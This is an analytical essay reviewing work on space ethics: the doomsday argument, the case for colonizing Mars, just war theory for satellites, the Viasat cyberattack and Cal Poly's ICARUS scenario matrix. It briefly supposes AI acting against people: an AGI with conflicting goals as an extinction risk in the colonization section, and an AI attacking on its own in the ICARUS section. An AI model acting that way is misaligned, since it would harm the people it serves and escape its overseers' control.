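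- At 39/40, 39 parts are over and one remains, so *f* = *p*/39.

The thing therefore has a 95 percent chance of lasting another 1/39 to 39 times its current age. Danaher introduces doomsday reasoning with a "normal" distribution, the bell curve, but Gott's argument requires a uniform one. A bell curve would put most observers near the middle of the thing's lifetime and give a narrower range.

Abney counts from August 2012, when the Voyager 1 probe entered interstellar space and, in his terms, humanity became an interstellar species. In 2019, about seven years after that date, Danaher calculated a future of between 66 days and 273 years. In December 2026, about 14.3 years after it, the same calculation gives a range of roughly 134 days to 560 years.

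The moment of observation is hardly random. Gott would not use the method at a wedding, because guests come to see the beginning of a marriage. Abney likewise chose a recent milestone and wrote about it within five years. Someone who had done the calculation the day after Voyager's crossing would have wrongly predicted a future of between 37 minutes and 39 days.

The method does better on large groups. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) applied it to the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper came out. Of the 312 cases he counted as settled, it was right in 295, or 94.6 percent. Gott also discusses a test that Caves proposed on 24 dogs, and warns against applying the formula to only the youngest ones. The same warning applies to Voyager's interstellar journey, which is still at a very early stage.

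Caves (2008) raises a deeper problem in *Predicting future duration from present age*, a follow-up to his earlier paper. He argues that the delta t argument does not let us predict a thing's unknown lifetime from its known age. If a thing lasts 100 years, a random visitor is equally likely to arrive in any of them. But to estimate the lifetime of a thing known only to be seven years old, the visitor also needs some idea of how common long and short lifetimes are.

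Gott uses a "vague prior", which gives a lifetime of *T* years a weight proportional to 1/*T*. The chance that the future is more than *Y* times as long as the past is then 1/(1 + *Y*), which produces the same limits of 1/39 and 39. This is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, and Gott accepts that real data can give a more precise answer. There is plenty of data about Voyager. Its generators are running down, so it will probably stop transmitting within about a decade, but the craft itself will drift for far longer than 560 years. Neither estimate depends on how long Voyager has been in interstellar space.

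With each year that passes, the upper limit grows by 39 years and the lower by about nine days, because Gott's assumption implies that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. This makes the argument an odd reason to hurry, since its warning grows milder with time. In 2019 it implied even odds that humanity's interstellar period would end within seven years. By late 2026 it implied even odds that the period would end within the next 14.

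A probe's lifetime is very weak evidence about when humans will go extinct. Voyager could stop transmitting while billions of people are still alive, or it could outlast everyone. In 1993, Gott estimated the futures of our species and of human spaceflight separately. He gave *Homo sapiens*, then about 200,000 years old, between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, and human spaceflight, then 32 years old, between 10 months and 1,248 years. He worried that spaceflight would end first and leave people stranded on Earth until some later disaster killed them.

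This argument for haste is better than Abney's, because settlers do need human spaceflight. Still, a canceled space program can start again. Gott's reasoning is also discouraging for settlers, since he writes in the abstract of his 1993 paper that humanity is unlikely to colonize the Galaxy.

Danaher adds that nobody has found signs of alien civilizations. Some obstacle, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the Great Filter, may stop intelligent species from spreading. If so, Danaher suggests, humanity's time in space may be short too. But the obstacle may be that life rarely begins, in which case humanity is already past it. If it instead destroys species after they reach space, moving to Mars may not protect humanity.

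### Survival as a reason to settle

People can worry about extinction without this arithmetic. Abney returned to the subject in "Ethics of Colonization: Arguments from Existential Risk", a four-page article in a 2019 special issue of *Futures* that he edited with Kelly Smith, a philosopher and biologist at Clemson. According to Clemson University, the issue grew out of an intense email exchange and a conference panel that Smith found both frustrating and stimulating.

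The issue opens with a debate among all fifteen contributors. *The Great Colonization Debate* (Smith, Abney et al., 2019) asks whether there is a duty to preserve humanity, whether that duty depends on humanity's good behavior, and whether anyone may send consenting people into a hellish situation. Some contributors thought people should stay out of space until they could look after Earth. Linda Billings, a NASA consultant, titled her essay "Colonizing other planets is a bad idea". Others thought colonies might be the best long-term chance of saving other species as well as humans, the only beings known to reason morally. James Schwartz asked, "What's the rush?", while Gonzalo Munévar argued for an obligation to colonize.

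Stoner, in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species* (2024), reduces the standard argument for colonies to two premises:

1. People ought to do whatever gives humanity the longest possible future.
2. Settling Mars would probably do that.

Most of the debate has been about whether colonies would work. Stoner argued in 2017 that people should not colonize Mars, because doing so would damage an object of great scientific interest. He also thought a colony would protect against few dangers, and joked that the dinosaurs died out for lack of blankets, not a space program.

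In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), Gottlieb replies that a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars, and that Mars could be a stepping stone to somewhere better. He assumes a duty to help humanity survive and asks whether it could outweigh the duty to leave Mars alone. Suppose a newly discovered pyramid contains a vial that offers the best hope of curing cancer, but reaching it would destroy the pyramid. Gottlieb thinks it would be permissible to go ahead, even with only a 30 percent chance of getting the vial. He regards 30 percent as a conservative estimate of a Mars colony's chance of success, and saving humanity matters even more than curing cancer.

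The two bets differ, though, because a cure would start saving lives at once, while a successful colony would save the species only if something then killed everyone on Earth and spared Mars. If the chance of that were 1 percent, a 30 percent chance of a working colony would amount to a 0.3 percent chance of saving humanity, which could still be worth a great deal. Gottlieb recognizes that the danger is less immediate than cancer, and compares a colony to health insurance, which people should buy before they fall ill.

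Gottlieb claims only that settling Mars is permissible. To show that it is obligatory, someone would have to defend the duty to survive, compare colonies with measures such as nuclear disarmament, weigh other duties, and explain why people alive now must begin. He cites an estimate that a lasting colony needs about 5,000 people. Gott proposed starting with eight people and about 500 tons of equipment, with robots doing some of the building before they arrived. The case for a refuge of thousands does not by itself justify sending a few scientists to Mars and back.

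*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) argues, citing Abney's 2019 article, that settlements are unlikely to die out together if they don't face the same disasters. If Earth and Mars each had a 10 percent chance of dying out in a given century, and the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1 percent. But if half of each planet's risk came from a danger that would strike both, the chance of losing both would be at least 5 percent. Gottlieb's example of a shared danger is an artificial general intelligence whose goals conflict with people's. It would probably reach every colony.

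Colonies could also create new dangers. Gottlieb discusses political scientist Daniel Deudney's warnings that space powers could steer asteroids at Earth and that settlers could become hostile strangers. In *Risks of space colonization*, Kovic (2021) calls colonization humanity's best chance of long-term survival, but thinks its risks could easily outweigh the benefits. Gottlieb concludes in favor of colonization, but without much confidence.

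Stoner's 2024 paper examines the duty itself. He lists Abney's 2019 article among works that defend it by arguing that anyone who rejects it is incoherent, misanthropic or both. He responds with a story about Bea, an explorer who crashes on a distant planet with no way to leave or call home. Its gentle, intelligent creatures befriend her but have no concept of moral duty. Then she discovers that her brain waves are killing them, along with thousands of other species. She can find no remedy, so she stops eating and dies.

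Bea is the only moral agent on the planet and, for all she knows, the last human anywhere. Her choice still makes sense, and she doesn't hate humanity, so her case shows that preferring an earlier extinction need not be incoherent or misanthropic. It does not show that survival has no value. Someone who agrees with Bea can still think humanity has a strong reason to survive, though not one that outweighs everything else, and Abney's exception for settlers may require no stronger claim.

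Stoner goes further and argues that people today should choose extinction, by having no more children, because they are destroying life on Earth as Bea was destroying it on her planet. He answers the objection that people could live less destructively by saying that they would then have to choose between changing and dying out. But if they can change, they have a reason to do that rather than die out. Bea's planet also recovers once she is gone, whereas Earth without people would have nobody to deflect the next large asteroid, which would kill other animals too.

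## War and cyberattacks in space

Sending machines instead of people makes exploration safer, but it may make war easier to start, since destroying a satellite kills no one in orbit. Armed forces already depend on satellites to watch for missile launches, guide weapons and carry messages. Mercado (2025) notes that the US Space Force's budget nearly doubled from $15.4 billion in 2021 to $30 billion in 2024, and quotes a defense official who called space "a war-fighting domain".

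### Abney on robotic war

Abney's chapter "Space War and AI" appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, edited by Masakowski (2020). According to the chapter's abstract, conflicts will inevitably arise in space, and people may settle them by force because space has no established government. Abney argues that the space environment and the arrival of robotic fighters with superhuman capabilities will then require rethinking the ethics of war. His argument covers attacks from space on Earth as well as fighting in space.

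Moral thinking about war developed around armies on land, where wreckage stays where it falls and soldiers can surrender. Orbit has almost no people in it, and fragments of a destroyed satellite travel at several kilometers per second through regions that every country uses. These differences matter, but they don't always require new moral principles. For example, a rule against excessive harm to civilians can cover debris once someone has worked out whom the debris endangers.

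Abney's claim about the robots is harder to assess. In another chapter of the same book, Pauline Shanks Kaurin and Casey Hart argue that even the most sophisticated AI is an instrument of war, on a continuum with swords and chariots, and cannot be an agent. If they are right, responsibility stays with the people who build and use the machines. Abney's claim could still hold, because it concerns what the machines can do. A weapon that acts faster than its commander can think limits the commander's control, even if the weapon is not an agent.

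PhilPeople also lists an earlier work by Abney on war robots. Its abstract suggests that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers because they don't feel anger or fatigue. That advantage may matter less in orbit, where the more likely mistake is misreading what is happening. A satellite that approaches another may be inspecting it, refueling it or preparing to attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system misidentified sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to judge whether the warning was real.

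American plans since 2025 would leave less time to judge whether a launch is an attack. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile defense that would include interceptors in orbit, a project now called Golden Dome. The interceptors would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, which lasts about three to five minutes. An interceptor needs part of that time to reach its target, so people would have to decide beforehand which launches to treat as attacks. A rocket carrying a crew or a weather satellite can look much like a missile at that stage. This is a concrete example of Abney's worry about superhuman capabilities, though the capability here is speed and the software need not be very intelligent.

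### A satellite that serves soldiers and civilians

"Does Just War Theory Extend to the Space Frontier?" is a chapter in *Military Space Ethics*, a collection edited by Coleman, Coleman and colleagues (2022). The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group lists the chapter without naming its author. It is probably Lin, since he co-edited the collection and is the only Cal Poly contributor whose biography the bookseller prints.

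Just war theory is the body of moral principles on when states may start a war and how they may fight it. Three of its tests bear on satellites:

- Discrimination requires fighters to attack military targets and never to aim at civilians.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. A similar test applies to the decision to start a war.
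- Last resort allows a state to start a war only when no peaceful means has a reasonable chance of working.

The first two are also legal rules. A law article, *Applying Core Principles of International Humanitarian Law*, notes that almost none of that law's treaty provisions expressly extend to space. However, Article III of the Outer Space Treaty narrows this gap by requiring states to follow international law there.

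Suppose a country at war controls its drones through a commercial satellite that also connects clinics, cash machines and fishing boats in six countries. May its enemy attack this dual-use satellite?

On the usual view, a civilian object becomes a military target when an army's use of it contributes to the fighting and disabling it would bring a definite advantage. A civilian satellite that an army's drones depend on therefore passes the test of discrimination, but it becomes a civilian object again if the army moves its traffic elsewhere. In October 2022 a Russian official said that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could be legitimate targets. Ukraine's forces relied heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's network of thousands of satellites. But each satellite passes over Ukraine for only a few minutes before another replaces it, so destroying one would bring very little advantage.

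The choice of weapon also matters. A missile destroys the clinics' connection along with the army's, while jamming, which drowns out a radio signal with noise, might block the drones near the front and leave the rest of the network working.

Under proportionality, the attackers must count the patients the clinics can't treat and the crews who can't call for help. If they use a missile, they must also count the risk from debris, which could endanger other countries' satellites for decades. If the military gain is a few days' disruption before the army finds another satellite, the missile would be very hard to justify, while jamming for one night might be justified. The answer also depends on things the attackers may not know, such as whether the clinics have a landline.

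The Forge's *Book Review Military Space Ethics* describes a chapter in which Jessica West, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, compares war in space to urban warfare because civilians and their services surround the target. The comparison fits the density of civilian uses but works less well for warnings, since people can leave a city before a battle but a bank can't quickly stop using satellites. According to the review, about 500 of some 3,000 satellites were military, and perhaps as many were dual-use. The total number of satellites has more than tripled since.

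The requirement of last resort applies to starting a war, not to each attack within one. If the two countries were still at peace, disabling the satellite might start a war, so the attacker would first have to try protest, negotiation and other peaceful means. This test is harder to follow in space because satellites move on predictable paths and are difficult to protect. The side that strikes first may blind the other, and a government that waits for diplomacy to fail gives up that advantage.

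Jamming and hacking are a further difficulty because governments may not regard them as war. The political philosopher Michael Walzer has suggested separate principles for force short of war, such as no-fly zones. Similar principles may suit the jamming of satellites. But a government that considers hacking a mild measure will be tempted to use it early, and the victim may see it as more serious.

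### The debris argument

The group's longest work on conflict in space is *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024), a 95-page report that Lin, Abney and four Cal Poly colleagues wrote under their National Science Foundation grant. They define a space cyberattack as an unauthorized, non-physical attack on any part of a space system, including spacecraft and ground stations. The definition includes jamming and spoofing (sending a false signal that a receiver takes for a real one).

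Lin and his colleagues identify at least seven drivers of the problem. The one that does most to support their forecast about war is debris:

1. A physical attack in orbit creates fragments.
2. The fragments endanger everyone's satellites, including the attacker's.
3. A rational state will therefore avoid physical attacks in orbit.
4. A cyberattack can disable a satellite without creating fragments, so cyberattacks will probably be the main form of conflict in space.

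The summary on Cal Poly's page for *Outer Space Cyberattacks* puts this cautiously, as a consideration that weighs in favor of cyber operations.

The first two steps are well supported. In 2025 the European Space Agency estimated that more than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than a centimeter were in orbit, each big enough to wreck a satellite. A Chinese test of an anti-satellite weapon in 2007, about 850 kilometers up, produced more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track. Debris at that altitude can stay in orbit for many decades.

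The third step is weaker. The United States, China, India and Russia have all destroyed their own satellites with missiles. In November 2021, a Russian test created more than 1,500 trackable fragments, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft. Russia went ahead with the test even though it had a good deal to lose. But a test is not a war, and a government may want to show that it has a weapon so that it never has to use it.

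*Outer Space Cyberattacks* cites a United Nations vote of 154 to 8 against destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. That was the November 2022 count in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The full Assembly adopted the resolution the next month by 155 to 9, with China and Russia opposed and India abstaining. The nonbinding resolution calls on states to give up the tests, but not the missiles.

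Debris also harms some states more than others. A state with five satellites has far less to lose than one with thousands, although it may still depend on foreign satellites for navigation and weather forecasts. The harm depends on altitude too. The United States in 2008 and India in 2019 hit targets below 300 kilometers, where air resistance brings most fragments down within weeks or months. An attacker who can choose a low target can avoid much of the long-term damage.

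The risk of debris also gives states no reason to avoid attacking targets on the ground. A missile that destroys a control station leaves a satellite without a controller but creates no debris in orbit. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that states will avoid explosions and collisions in space. They could still attack ground targets with ordinary bombs, or use lasers to blind a satellite's sensors.

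Lin and his colleagues count jamming, which is already common in wars on Earth, as a cyberattack, and this broad definition makes their forecast easier to fulfill. If they mean that states will jam signals more often than they blow up satellites, they are almost certainly right, and hardly anyone would disagree. The claim that states will mostly hack each other's spacecraft is more interesting but has less support. Hacking takes long preparation, the victim may fix the weakness before the attacker uses it, and commanders can't easily confirm that a hack has worked.

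The fourth step assumes that a disabled satellite is harmless, but a satellite that has lost contact with its operators can't avoid others. In 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands after a malfunction and drifted past other satellites for months while still transmitting. The danger is greater for a large fleet in low orbit. Starlink's satellites made about 144,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2025. Sarah Thiele and colleagues estimated in *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) that if all satellites lost the ability to maneuver, a serious collision would be likely within days, whereas in 2018 it would have taken months.

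A cyberattack on one satellite usually doesn't cause a debris problem, but one that disables a whole fleet might. A rational state would have reason to fear both missiles and large-scale hacking.

### The Viasat attack

The best-known space cyberattack began about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Attackers broke into the ground network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat, and disabled customers' modems. The satellite was unharmed. *Outer Space Cyberattacks* notes that the attack also cut off tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe and stopped the remote monitoring of nearly 6,000 wind turbines. The turbines kept running. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

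The attack is weaker support for the debris argument than it seems, because Russia had good reasons to hack one company's modems rather than destroy a satellite even if its planners never considered debris. Russia had shown three months earlier that it could destroy a satellite, but that target was less than 500 kilometers up, while KA-SAT orbits at about 36,000 kilometers. Hitting KA-SAT would have been a different technical problem and an open attack on American property.

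Ukraine's army and government used the network, so it could count as a military target. But the attackers disabled modems across Europe with little regard for who owned them, which violates the principle of discrimination. The known harm to civilians was modest, mainly weeks without internet for some while Viasat sent replacement modems. The military gain may also have been modest. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian official, first described a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the satellite links had been a backup for landlines. These points do not affect the requirement of last resort, because Russia was starting a war of aggression, which even a careful cyberattack could not have made just.

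### The ICARUS matrix

Lin and his colleagues think public discussion returns too often to a few familiar scenarios, such as a hacked satellite or a jammed signal, and that defenders who lack imagination will be taken by surprise. Their remedy is the ICARUS matrix, a table for generating new scenarios. Cal Poly's *ICARUS Matrix* has five columns with twenty entries each:

| Column | Examples of entries |
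|---|---|
| Threat actors | Major space-faring states, insiders, organized crime |
| Motivations | Warfare, blackmail, boredom |
| Cyberattack methods | Signals jamming, social engineering, software supply chain |
| Victims and stakeholders | Corporations, scientific organizations, unions |
| Space capabilities affected | Satellite navigation, asteroid detection, space tourism |

A user picks an entry from each of two or more columns and works out a story that connects them. For example, the entries might be a state's proxies, a desire for influence, the software supply chain, a smaller space-faring state and space traffic management. In one possible story, two countries are in a dispute over a sea border, and a group working for the larger one tampers with the collision warnings that the smaller one buys from a private supplier. The smaller country's operators waste fuel dodging objects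 that aren't there, learn to distrust the warnings, and then ignore a real one, so two satellites collide.

An official could use this scenario to ask whether the country has a second source of warnings, whether and how soon the supplier must tell its other customers about the tampering, and whether the victim may respond with force when nobody has died and the larger country denies any connection with the group. The scenario also produces debris without a missile, a possibility that the debris argument makes easy to overlook.

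Lin and his colleagues count 4,084,000 possible prompts. Each of the five columns has twenty entries and can also be left blank, which gives 21⁵ = 4,084,101 combinations. The count excludes the one combination that leaves every column blank and the 100 that use only a single entry. About 78 percent of the prompts (20⁵, or 3.2 million) use all five columns.

The number of prompts is a poor guide to the number of useful scenarios, because many prompts are shorter versions of others and some make no sense, such as one that pairs unwilling noncombatants with boredom as their motive. Lin and his colleagues describe the table as a starting list that users can extend. They leave out the time and place of an attack because they regard these as depending on the rest of the scenario. They use time and place instead to arrange 42 sample scenarios, which range from attacks on Earth to attacks in interstellar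 space.

AI appears in three of the columns, as an actor, a method and a victim. It could be a victim if an attacker deceived the software that steers a rover. The actor entry could mean either a program that carries out a person's orders or one that attacks on its own, and who is to blame differs greatly between the two. Shanks Kaurin and Hart would presumably move the actor entry to the methods column.

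The matrix has no column for likelihood or severity. It therefore gives interference with navigation signals, which is common and usually survivable, the same weight as an attack on a space hotel's life support, which would be rare and could kill everyone aboard. This is defensible, because nobody can estimate the odds of an attack that has never happened, and people who start by asking what is likely will tend to list what they have already seen. Lin and his colleagues also raise impact and probability as questions to discuss once a scenario is finished. But a satellite operator with money for only three defenses has to rank the dangers, and four million prompts make that harder.

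Records of past incidents could help with the ranking. In 2020, James Pavur and Ivan Martinovic compiled a chronology of more than 100 satellite hacking incidents and their own matrix of threats. Such records are most informative about familiar attacks, so they would complement the ICARUS matrix, not replace it.

### Reception and recent incidents

The group prepared the report through two expert workshops on space cybersecurity, one at Stanford's Hoover Institution in March 2023 and one on imagining new scenarios at Cal Poly in March 2024. In April 2024, it helped organize a workshop on AI ethics in space at an MIT Media Lab conference. The cybersecurity trade press covered the report when it came out that June, and the group followed up with articles in *The Conversation* and the industry magazine *Via Satellite*.

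Cal Poly lets anyone use or change the matrix for free, but it isn't clear that anyone outside the group has tested it. In a simple test, two teams of similar experts could spend an afternoon inventing scenarios, one with the matrix and one without. Judges who didn't know which team wrote each scenario could then rate them for novelty and plausibility. If the matrix only made the scenarios stranger, it would have failed at its main purpose.

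Checking the matrix against later events is less informative, because it has an entry for "unknown" actors and almost any attack would fit. In March 2025 a hacking group called Lab Dookhtegan claimed to have cut the satellite communications of 116 Iranian ships, and in August it claimed another attack on 64. In January 2026 users in Iran reported heavy interference with Starlink terminals while the government was shutting down the internet during mass protests. The matrix has entries for both cases, including ideological groups as actors and social movements as victims.

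The Iranian interference tests the debris argument in another way. The government jammed Starlink's signals on the ground to silence the foreign network over its own territory. It could have made that choice without considering debris, because shooting down a few of Starlink's thousands of satellites would not have worked.

Some attacks require little imagination. In October 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland showed that they could pick up unencrypted phone calls, text messages and military communications from satellites with about $800 of ordinary equipment on a roof. Some of the companies involved encrypted their traffic after the researchers warned them.
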